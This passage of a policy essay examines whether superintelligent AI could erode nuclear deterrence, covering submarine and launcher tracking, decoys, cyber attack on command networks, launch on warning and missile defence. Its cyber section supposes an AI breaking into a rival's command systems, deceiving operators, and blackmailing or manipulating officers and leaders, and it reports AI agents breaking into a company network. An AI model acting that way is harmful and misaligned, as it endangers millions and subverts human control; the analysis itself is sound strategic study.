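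A drone could instead wait outside a base and follow a submarine out. Keeping up would take a lot of energy, because the power needed to move through water rises with roughly the cube of speed, so going from 5 to 20 knots takes about 64 times as much power. A nuclear submarine can run at high speed for days, although this makes it louder and might bring it towards another drone. Power and radio communication are easier for surface drones. *Sea Hunter*, an American drone ship launched in 2016 to follow quiet diesel submarines, has sailed from California to Hawaii almost without a crew. The US government has not shown publicly that it can follow a submarine for weeks while the submarine tries to escape.

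Experts disagree widely about what these sensors could do together. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University used a structured exercise in expert judgement and concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, even with countermeasures. The former American arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warned in 2021 that ubiquitous sensors and big-data analysis could expose both submarines and mobile missiles. Tom Stefanick worked through the likely moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

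These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, since the 2050s are more than 20 years away. Pimpale's 2026 essay is the outlier, because he expects AI to make the necessary hardware affordable by the mid-2030s. Cheaper satellites and drones would put more sensors in more places, but they would not make seawater clearer or a submarine's wake larger. Superintelligence would help the searcher most if it found a new physical signal or a better way to use a known one. Nobody can rule this out, but oceanographers have been looking for such signals since the 1960s, and Soviet attack submarines carried instruments that sampled the water for traces of another submarine's wake.

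### How far a launcher can drive

A truck on land is easier to see than a submarine, but it can move much faster relative to the size of its hiding place. If a launcher can drive at speed $v$ and the attacker last saw it a time $t$ ago, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

A launcher that drives at 60 km/h for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 30 km of its starting point, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The table shows how quickly this area grows. Its last column gives the area divided by what one warhead could cover if it destroyed launchers within 5 km. In practice, an attacker would need more warheads than the column shows, because the circles they cover have to overlap to leave no gaps.

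| Time since last sighting | Radius | Area | Minimum number of warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 km | 3 km² | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 36 |
| 2 hours | 120 km | 45,239 km² | 576 |

With a gap of 30 minutes, hitting 100 launchers would take at least 3,600 warheads, about twice as many as the United States has deployed. A launcher that keeps to roads is much easier to hit. On a single road without junctions, it could be at most 30 km away in either direction, and six warheads would cover those 60 km. Every junction adds another stretch of road to attack, so the number of warheads needed depends on the local road network.

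*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports similar results from a more detailed RAND model. Three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads, delivered by submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight time, would cover one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough, and with flight times of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work. But the attacker would have to base those weapons very near the launchers, and the rival would notice.

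The search area depends on how far the launcher could have moved since the weapon last received its position, and that update may come well after launch. A missile that could take a new position one minute before impact and steer towards it would need to cover only about three square kilometres. Geist and Lohn say this would require extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of the flight. It would also require sensors that followed the launcher throughout the attack. A superintelligence could plausibly design such a missile, so better weapons might shrink the search area even if the satellites did not improve.

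### Radar satellites

Pimpale thinks the constellation he proposes for finding submarines could also locate mobile launchers. This claim is much better supported than the one about wakes, because commercial radar satellites already make images that show details smaller than half a metre. Keeping the gaps between observations short is harder. A satellite in low orbit crosses the ground at about 7 km per second, so it is over any one place for only a few minutes. If each satellite could watch everything within 1,000 km, covering the whole Earth at the same time would take at least 160 satellites. Overlap, limited power and the blind strip directly below each radar would probably raise this to several hundred.

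A satellite that takes detailed images can cover only a small part of the ground it passes over. A moving truck also smears in the image or appears hundreds of metres from its actual position. Tracking it requires a different technique, moving-target indication, which detects vehicles by the change in frequency of their radar echoes. This method loses a truck that stops or drives at right angles to the beam. A tracking system would have to switch between the two techniques without confusing the missile launcher with other trucks nearby.

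The United States has tried to build satellites for this before. In 2000, Congress cancelled Discoverer II, which was meant to lead to 24 of them. The government cancelled a successor, Space Radar, in 2008. Cost was a major reason for both decisions, which supports Pimpale's view that cheaper hardware would matter. In 2023, the US Air Force retired the last of its JSTARS aircraft, which had tracked ground vehicles by radar since the Gulf War.

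The United States is now putting a replacement into orbit. Since May 2024 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has launched well over a hundred small satellites, but it does not reveal what sensors they carry. It is also working with the US Space Force on satellites that track moving ground vehicles. Pimpale says the first satellite in an American radar constellation will launch in 2028. Even without superintelligence, a country that already launches thousands of communications satellites could easily launch several hundred radar satellites. By the early 2030s, therefore, long gaps between satellite observations may no longer protect a missile launcher on an open road.

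### Hunting launchers in practice

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Long and Green argued that American intelligence had been much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than outside analysts believed. According to Geist and Lohn, American planners studied how the Soviet Union moved its launchers, which narrowed the area they would have to bombard. In the late 1980s the United States also worked on an AI project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, to turn reconnaissance data into target plans for B-2 bombers, but the system was never tested in war.

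Coalition aircraft had little success hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles, many of them from mobile launchers. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against the Scud force, and pilots reported destroying around 80 launchers, but the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Pilots saw a missile being launched on 42 occasions, but they located the launcher well enough to drop a weapon on only eight. Iraqi crews hid their vehicles, left the launch site within minutes and set out convincing decoys.

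Long and Green's cases and the Scud hunt differ mainly in how long the United States had to prepare. It had studied Soviet forces for decades, but it had only a few months to get ready for Iraq. A state planning a first strike would have years, so the Cold War is the better guide to how much it might know beforehand, though the Gulf War better shows what happens once launchers scatter and crews know that someone is hunting them.

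Sensors have improved since 1991. In June 2025 Israel's military said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in a twelve-day war. Israel had prepared for years, and its aircraft and drones controlled the sky over much of Iran, but Iran still fired missiles until the last day. Against a nuclear power, a campaign this slow and incomplete would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

### Could enough computing power see through deception?

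General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted in 1996 that by 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Edward Geist's 2023 book, explains why Geist thinks such predictions keep failing. The data may be unreliable, because sensors break and enemies lie, so a computer needs a theory of which data to ignore. It cannot get that theory from the same data.

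Geist's other reason is the computational intractability that Fearon cites. If each of $n$ radar contacts might be either a launcher or a decoy, there are $2^n$ possible combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 contacts. More data rule out some combinations, but they also give the computer more to reconcile. For example, computers can quickly find the best match between vehicles in two satellite images. For the general problem with three or more images, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

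RAND's Edward Geist later addressed superintelligence directly in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), written with Moon, which proposes a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI. One such limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, cites work that uses this minimum to derive lower bounds on the energy needed for intelligence. At room temperature, all the electricity the world generates in a year could erase about $4 \times 10^{40}$ bits. If checking each combination erased only one bit, that would be enough to check every combination for about 135 contacts, but far too little for 300.

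But a good program does not check every combination. Lin points out that Geist's intractability result applies to the worst case, and that real battlefields may usually be easier. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is also intractable in the worst case, yet in 2006 a team announced the proven shortest route through 85,900 points. Launchers also simplify the problem because they are large, need fuel and guards, and cannot jump from one road to another.

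Hunting for missiles is harder than this example for two reasons. First, a rival can deliberately create hard cases, whereas the salesman's cities stay where they are. Second, Lin offers approximate answers as a way around intractability, but they would be of little use to an attacker. An answer guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the best possible would be excellent for planning deliveries, but in a first strike it might mean missing half the launchers.

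Limits on information are a better argument than limits on computation. If ten decoys give off exactly the same signals as one launcher, no computer can do better than a one-in-eleven guess from those signals, however long it runs. Real decoys are never perfect, so the difficulty depends on how many readings the searcher needs. *From AGI to ASI* mentions theory on how many examples a learner needs before it can generalise, and a similar calculation applies here. Suppose a launcher and a decoy differ on some measurement by as much as the typical error in one reading. The searcher would then need about 38 independent readings to tell them apart with an error rate of one in a thousand, or about 3,800 if the difference were a tenth as large.

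A superintelligence could look for another measurement on which the two differ more, such as the weight of the truck on a bridge or the behaviour of its guards. Geist's argument therefore leaves open whether hidden forces will stay hidden, but it shows that intelligence alone would not be enough to find them, because the searcher also needs sensors that record a real difference.

### What the hider can do

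Decoys are often cheap. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. A state could also build many shelters for each real missile. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit them all. The government dropped the plan in 1981, after strong opposition in the western states where the shelters would have gone. Building more real launchers also gives an attacker more targets, and it adds weapons, but each launcher costs much more than a decoy.

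Some countermeasures against satellites are simple. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could hang netting over its roads. Radar can pass through ordinary cloth netting, so the net would need to contain metal, but chicken wire would do. Winter-Levy added that the state could drive its launchers faster. Raising their speed from 60 to 85 km/h doubles the area an attacker has to cover. In a crisis, the state could also attack the satellites.

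A navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or use noise to drown out the sound of the real one. It could also send escorts to drive off anything waiting outside a base. Russia and China can keep their submarines in nearby seas and protect them with aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. This gives the searcher a smaller area to cover than the open ocean, but its drones and submarines would have to survive there.

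A state could even move some missiles into lakes. North Korea said it had launched a ballistic missile from beneath a reservoir in September 2022. Foreign submarines cannot reach a lake, but a nuclear barrage could cover a small one. Covering Lake Baikal in Russia would be harder, because its area is about 31,700 square kilometres. If each warhead could sink a submarine within 5 km, an attacker would need at least 400 warheads. Russia would have to build the submarines at the lake or haul them in by land, and their purpose would be obvious.

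AI can also help hide submarines and mobile missiles. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine false radio signals, manipulated images, radar deception and physical objects made to fool image-recognition programs. Geist expects the methods that might find submarines to be among the best for hiding them. Lin adds that a country knows its own missiles better than an attacker does, so it can test countermeasures on them and keep the results secret.

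Experts have disagreed for years about whether AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. At a RAND workshop in May 2017, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target them. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate realistic fakes, thought states could always use such fakes to protect their launchers. Geist and Lohn call people with this second view "Subversionists". They also describe "Complacents", who think the problem is too hard for AI, and "Alarmists", who worry that even an algorithm that barely works would frighten a rival into striking first or building more weapons.

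The Subversionists' argument is weaker if only one side has superintelligence. The fakes that fool today's image-recognition programs might not fool a much more capable system, and a rival with inferior AI could not test its fakes against that system. The leading side might also locate the launchers by stealing a patrol schedule or hacking a logistics computer, which would make even the best decoys useless.

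The rival can limit that danger by choosing routes at random. Fearon lists randomisation among the defender's options in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. If a crew rolls dice at each junction, there is no schedule to steal, and no amount of intelligence can predict a fair roll. The attacker would have to watch the truck itself or read the crew's messages after the roll. The crew can stay off the radio for hours, but it must still be able to receive an order to launch.

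## Cyber attack on nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons and carries out that order. Even a missile crew that no enemy can find has to receive an order before it fires. An attacker that could block the order would not have to destroy every weapon to prevent a launch, at least while the order was blocked.

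Some states may launch on warning, firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. Pimpale divides this process into six steps, from the first evidence of an attack, through the leaders' decision and the order to the crews, to the missiles clearing their silos. A long delay at any step could prevent the launch. A state that waits for the first explosions has more time, but it still needs a living decision-maker and a way to reach the crews.

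The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and control systems, according to the retired American general Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Many ordinary military networks also feed information into these systems, or could. An attacker would therefore have many possible ways in, but would struggle to predict what effect a break-in would have.

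### How superintelligence could block retaliation

A cyber attack mainly needs software and knowledge of the target, while most parts of a disarming strike need new hardware. Pimpale therefore thinks AI research would help an attacker more directly with a cyber attack than with any other part of the strike. A state with a lead of only a few months could not build thousands of interceptors in that time, but its AI might find flaws in a rival's software.

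The AI would study designs and code stolen by spies, look for flaws that human experts had missed, and gain access to the rival's systems long before any war. When the strike began, it might hide the incoming missiles from the rival's operators, show them contradictory reports, or delay the launch order. Half an hour of confusion would give the attacker's warheads time to reach the rival's silos.

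AI systems can already break into real networks, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for cyber skills. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

Success in a test, or against a company, would not show that an AI could disable a nuclear command network. Testers usually build a simulated network with a known way in, and a model that fails can try again. Companies mostly run widely used software on machines connected to the internet. A nuclear command network may run unique, secret software on isolated machines, and an attacker could not practise on a copy unless it had stolen enough information to build one. An AI that succeeded in 30% of its attempts would worry any company that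 faces thousands of them, but a state that could attack only once would have a 70% chance of failing.

### Isolation, old hardware and backup channels

Goldstein and Salib point out that nobody can hack nuclear weapons directly, because the weapons are not on a network, but an attacker might get into the systems that transmit launch orders. Engineers can "air-gap" such systems by keeping them disconnected from outside networks, but people still carry data, software updates and spare parts across the gap. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached the control systems of an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Its makers could wait months for it to spread, and the day on which a centrifuge broke hardly mattered. Malware for a first strike would have to work everywhere within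 the same few minutes.

Old equipment also helps the defender somewhat. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends messages to nuclear forces. Few outsiders understand such machines, and many of the machines cannot connect to modern equipment. But they lack modern protections, and replacing them introduces new code with new flaws.

Backup channels make a bigger difference. Suppose each of the six steps depends on one component, and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of disabling each. It then has an 88% chance of breaking the chain somewhere. Now suppose each step has $n$ independent components, any one of which is enough. If the attacker disables each component with probability $q$, its chance of breaking the chain is

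$$1-(1-q^n)^6.$$

With three components per step, the attacker's chance of success falls from 88% to 15%. But if it could disable each component 90% of the time, it would succeed more than 99.9% of the time despite the backups. Redundancy therefore helps much less against an attacker who can get into almost anything. It also fails if all three components run the same faulty software, which states can avoid by using very different communication methods, such as cables, satellites, radio and aircraft.

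Breaking the chain once would stop a launch on warning, but the leaders could try again later. In October 2010 an American base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes because of a fault in a circuit card. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. An attacker that caused the same failure and also blocked the aircraft would have had 45 minutes to destroy the 50 silos.

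In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says that a cyber attack would disable a command network only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Sabotaging the weapons might have a longer effect, but he expects that to be temporary too. A half-hour delay could be enough against silos, which the attacker can already find, but it would be of little use against a hidden submarine, whose crew can wait weeks for someone to restore contact. A cyber attack would make a disarming strike easier, but the attacker would still have to find the hidden forces.

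The attacker would also have no safe way to check that its malware worked. A full test on the real network might expose it, and Pimpale warns that if the rival detected the probing, it might raise its alert level and disperse its forces. The rival could also build a false network for intruders to find. A superintelligence might rehearse on a replica, but the replica would include only what the attacker had discovered. Shanahan thinks no current simulation can capture how the American system would behave in a real crisis, even though Americans know its design.

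Fearon expects cyber attacks to make governments less sure of their own forces too. When a system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy caused the fault. If both sides have this problem, starting a war looks riskier, and he thinks this could mildly favor peace. But if one side's AGI could remove every intruder from its own systems and disable the enemy's systems, Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen a conventional attack in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic.

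### Fearon's threats and responses

Fearon considers an AGI that quickly learns to enter another country's command network and disable it or take it over. He proposes air-gapping the network thoroughly, which he says states already do to a significant degree and could do much more strictly. Some links, such as those to submarines on patrol, have to use radio. For these he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

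Printed codes would make launch orders very hard to forge, since even a superintelligence cannot deduce a random number it has never seen. But an attacker could prevent retaliation by blocking the real order, by jamming the radio or disabling the transmitter, and the codes would not help the order get through. Fearon's answer therefore works better against a takeover than against a blockage. Against a blockage, the defender has to rely on spare channels and on forces that can wait.

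In the second threat, the AGI gets around the air gap by brainwashing or blackmailing the system's operators or the country's leaders. Fearon says he is not sure what anyone could do about this, and that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world. That is reasonable if the AGI can control minds at will, because a state that controlled a rival's president would not need to attack.

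Less extreme manipulation is harder to dismiss. An AI that couldn't brainwash a president might still be able to blackmail a few technicians. Shanahan worries about fake audio or video of political and military leaders, and about disinformation that distorts the signs officials use to judge whether an attack is coming. If ten minutes of hesitation were enough, a fake would only have to fool people briefly.

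Many nuclear forces require two people to act together before a weapon can launch. This prevents one rogue officer from starting a war, but it also lets either officer stop a launch. If an attacker secretly recruited one officer in 100, about 2% of two-person crews would include a saboteur. The other 98% could still fire, so an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would do much better to recruit the few people who relay the order to every crew. A state can reduce this danger by sending orders through separate teams who do not know each other.

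### Launch on warning and the Petrov false alarm

Decapitation is an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. Pimpale thinks handing authority to a backup would probably take more than 30 minutes, which is longer than a missile's flight. A state that fears decapitation can plan to launch on warning, while its leaders are alive and its networks work. But it then has to trust its sensors, because it can't recall an intercontinental missile if the warning turns out to be false.

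American officials have long been wary of launching missiles on warning of an attack. In 1960 a planning board of the National Security Council recommended waiting until a bomb had exploded. A 1981 directive said the United States should not rely on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it would do. In 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told in a phone call at night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A minute before he was going to call President Carter, he learned from a second call that it was a false alarm.

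The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile exhaust.

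Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible but uncertain, because Petrov could not order a launch, his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles, and the Soviet Union generally planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The case still shows how much can depend on someone noticing that a warning makes no sense. A future intruder could make a false warning harder to recognize by planting radar tracks that matched the false satellite data.

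AI could help or hurt an officer in Petrov's position. Faster detection would give leaders more time to think. But engineers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, because no large nuclear attack has ever happened. The officer might also trust the system too much. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it had not pointed out and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

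### Delegation and Perimeter

A government can also let officers fire nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s. Each British prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, for them to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Cutting communications with London would therefore not reliably prevent retaliation.

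Delegation lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though other accounts are less dramatic.

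According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, some states have systems that can launch a retaliatory strike even after an attacker disables their command networks. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. Horowitz says in most accounts Perimeter monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody replied, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Pimpale says the authority went to people in a bunker, who made the final decision. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

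Perimeter could make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. It could also register an accident as an attack. A cyber attack would increase that danger, since an intruder who cut off the General Staff's communications would create one of the conditions under which Perimeter transfers launch authority. The Soviet general Andrian Danilevich said in an interview that planners had considered making the system fully automatic but decided that the risk of accidental war was too great.

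### Which states would automate

Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects to lose its leaders and missiles within minutes may accept the risk of a faster but less reliable system, which would offer little to a state that is sure it can retaliate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made a similar argument about automation in general in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), and added that a state might threaten to automate its launches to coerce others. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. He also expects autocrats to like systems that depend on fewer people, because they often distrust their own officers.

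This theory is about AI for specific tasks, and nobody has yet been able to test it. Perimeter fits it fairly well. In the 1970s Soviet planners were confident that their silos could survive an attack. They built Perimeter as American missiles became more accurate, but even then they kept people in control of the decision to launch. Horowitz argues that militaries want their weapons to work and leaders do not want to lose control of them, which is a reason to expect similar caution elsewhere. A rival with superintelligence would put pressure on that caution, because it could make even Russia or China unsure of its ability to retaliate.

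### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise at the United Nations that year, although Shanahan notes that their paper does not mention AI. An early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI also contained such a promise, but the published version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

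Later statements have mostly repeated the principle. In December 2024 the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it under human authority. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain called in 2025 for legally binding limits. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that progress among the nuclear powers had been modest. They also said nuclear uses of AI were a low priority for the Pentagon, though it was introducing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks.

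The agreement between Biden and Xi is not binding, and neither country can easily inspect the other's software. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could order a launch because of a false warning from an AI without violating it. Shanahan thinks leaders should know what part AI played in the intelligence they receive, including AI in military systems that aren't considered nuclear.

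According to Horowitz, France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He does not list Russia, which has the largest arsenal and inherited Perimeter. He favours an agreement on human control, even an informal one, but expects the states that most fear decapitation to be the least willing to sign.

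## Missile defence and space-based interceptors

An attacker that missed a few launchers, or blocked a launch order too briefly, would still have to intercept the missiles fired in response. In his longer essay, Pimpale writes that missile defence is what makes a first strike viable. He proposes thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks the physics and engineering obstacles to a perfect defence are even greater than those to a disarming strike.

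### What a defender can hit, and when

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes of its flight, called the boost phase. During this phase the missile is large and bright and still carries all its warheads, so a single hit can keep them all from reaching their targets. In the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the warheads coast through space along with everything else the missile released. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute. These times come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which examined whether the United States could stop missiles from North Korea.

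Air slows light decoys much more than heavy warheads, so a defender can tell them apart in the terminal phase. But the interceptors have to be close to whatever they protect. The American THAAD system, designed to stop shorter-range missiles, has a range of up to 200 km. Even if engineers upgraded it so that one site could protect everything within that distance from an intercontinental missile, covering the contiguous United States would take at least 64 sites, and an enemy could send all its warheads at one of them.

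Israel's Iron Dome also works inside the atmosphere, but its success is little guide to whether defences could stop intercontinental missiles. Their warheads travel about seven times as fast as Iron Dome's targets and 100 times as far. A city can also survive a rocket that gets through Iron Dome.

### The American test record

The United States relies on intercepting intercontinental missiles in the midcourse phase. It has 44 ground-based interceptors for this, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that is meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

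The interceptor tests were easier than a war would be. The American Physical Society reports that only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and that in every successful test the target was brightly lit by the sun. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor data on the difference in advance. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures.

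To make up for misses, the operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of a hit and failures are independent, four have a 96% chance of at least one hit. But at four per object, 44 interceptors are enough for only 11 objects, so a single missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoys could use them all up.

The United States is adding more interceptors, but slowly. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21 of a new type from about 2028 and use ten more for tests, and each will cost more than half a billion dollars. In November 2020, a navy ship near Hawaii destroyed a target with intercontinental range using a smaller interceptor, the SM-3 IIA. The test conditions were favourable, but the navy could buy hundreds of these interceptors.

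### Why decoys work in space

Space has no air to slow a balloon, so a balloon and a warhead released together follow the same path. An attacker can make balloons from thin plastic coated with aluminium and put the warhead inside one of them, where radar cannot detect it directly. The attacker can also give every balloon a different shape, coating and temperature, so that none stands out. The current kill vehicle first detects these objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and it cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds.

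AI might find differences between warheads and decoys that current software misses. A balloon with a heavy warhead inside could wobble differently from an empty one, or cool more slowly. The attacker could put small weights and heaters in the empty balloons to hide these differences. No program can distinguish objects that produce the same measurements, but an attacker with inferior AI could not rule out that a better system would tell its balloons apart. American intelligence agencies said in 1999 that Russia and China had both been developing such countermeasures for decades.

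An attacker could also blind the defence's sensors with nuclear explosions in space. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. The explosions might also make the sky too bright for the kill vehicles' infrared sensors. More capable software would not help much if the sensors recorded only noise.

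### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of place

Hitting a missile before it releases its decoys avoids most of this difficulty, but an interceptor has only a few minutes to reach it. Interceptors launched from ships or from ground bases outside Russia or China are too far away to reach missiles from silos deep inside those countries in time. Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over the silos, but a satellite about 500 km up circles the Earth every 95 minutes and spends most of that time far from any given silo.

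The geometry shows how many satellites this requires. Suppose interceptors orbit at a distance $R$ of 6,900 km from the Earth's centre, and each can reach a missile within $r = 600$ km. Each then covers the following share of the sphere on which they all travel:

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi R^2} = \frac{600^2}{4 \times 6900^2} \approx \frac{1}{530}.$$

About 530 interceptors must therefore be in orbit for every one in range. If an enemy launches ten missiles together from one area, a defender that wants two shots at each needs 20 interceptors in range and about 10,600 in orbit. That provides 20 in range on average, but if the interceptors were spread at random, fewer than 20 would be in range almost half the time, so the defender has to space them carefully or buy more.

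The ratio improves if the missiles are widely spread, because interceptors too far from one silo field may be within range of another. It therefore looks somewhat better against launches from all over Russia than against ten missiles from one base.

An interceptor's reach depends on how long it can fly before the missile's engines burn out. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. The American Physical Society estimates that a defender could detect it, work out its course and fire after 65 seconds, which leaves about 220 seconds to reach it. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, and the interceptor would have only about 120. Halving the reach quadruples the number of satellites needed, so defending against the Hwasong-18 would take far more of them. A 30-second pause to confirm that the launch is real would use up about a quarter of the interceptor's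 flight time against the Hwasong-18, compared with about a seventh against the Hwasong-15.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These estimates assume only one perfectly reliable interceptor per missile and leave out Alaska and the northern edge of the country. They are higher than the simple formula suggests because the physicists wanted an interceptor in range at every moment, not just on average. The physicists add that machine learning might shorten the time needed to work out a missile's course, though nobody has measured by how much.

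The study assumes interceptors that fly at 4 km per second. Doubling that speed would roughly double their reach and cut the number needed to a quarter. With ordinary solid fuel, however, each interceptor would have to weigh about four times as much, so the total mass in orbit would hardly change. Better engineering could shrink the electronics and the kill vehicle, but the energy in chemical fuels limits how light a fast interceptor can be.

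Coverage also depends on the tilt of the orbits. Satellites spend extra time near the northern and southern limits of their tracks. At 40° north, near North Korea and China's large silo fields, orbits tilted 45° to the equator would provide more than twice as many interceptors as polar orbits. But interceptors in the 45° orbits would never come within 600 km of Russia's silos, which are farther north, and a submarine could avoid them by launching from the Arctic.

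Lasers would partly avoid this problem because their beams arrive almost instantly. If an orbiting laser could destroy missiles 3,000 km away, only about 21 lasers would have to be in orbit for each one in range, and each could fire repeatedly. Roughly calculated, a ten-megawatt laser with a four-metre mirror would need about half a minute to burn through a hardened missile at that distance. The electric lasers that armed forces are testing produce hundreds of kilowatts. A superintelligence might develop sufficiently powerful lasers, and no law of physics rules them out, but the satellites carrying them would be huge and few, which would make them attractive targets.

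### From Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a national missile shield. Early designs put many interceptors on each large satellite, which would have been an easy target. In the late 1980s, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory proposed Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains that each interceptor would sit inside a "life jacket", a small satellite with its own sensors, so the system would not need separate satellites to detect launches.

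President George H. W. Bush's administration cut the plan to about 1,000 interceptors, and the Clinton administration cancelled it in 1993. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union also banned space-based missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Several scientific reviews then rejected the idea. In 2012, the US National Academies concluded that space-based interceptors would cost at least ten times as much as any alternative.

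Launching satellites has since become far cheaper, and SpaceX's Starlink network alone has more than 10,000. Supporters of missile defence, including contributors to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025), argue that interceptors in orbit may now be viable. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says the Golden Dome programme that Washington is considering is more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, proposed 35 years earlier.

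President Trump ordered the Golden Dome project in January 2025. It would combine orbiting interceptors with more ground- and sea-based ones and new tracking satellites to protect the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion. He said he expected the system to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

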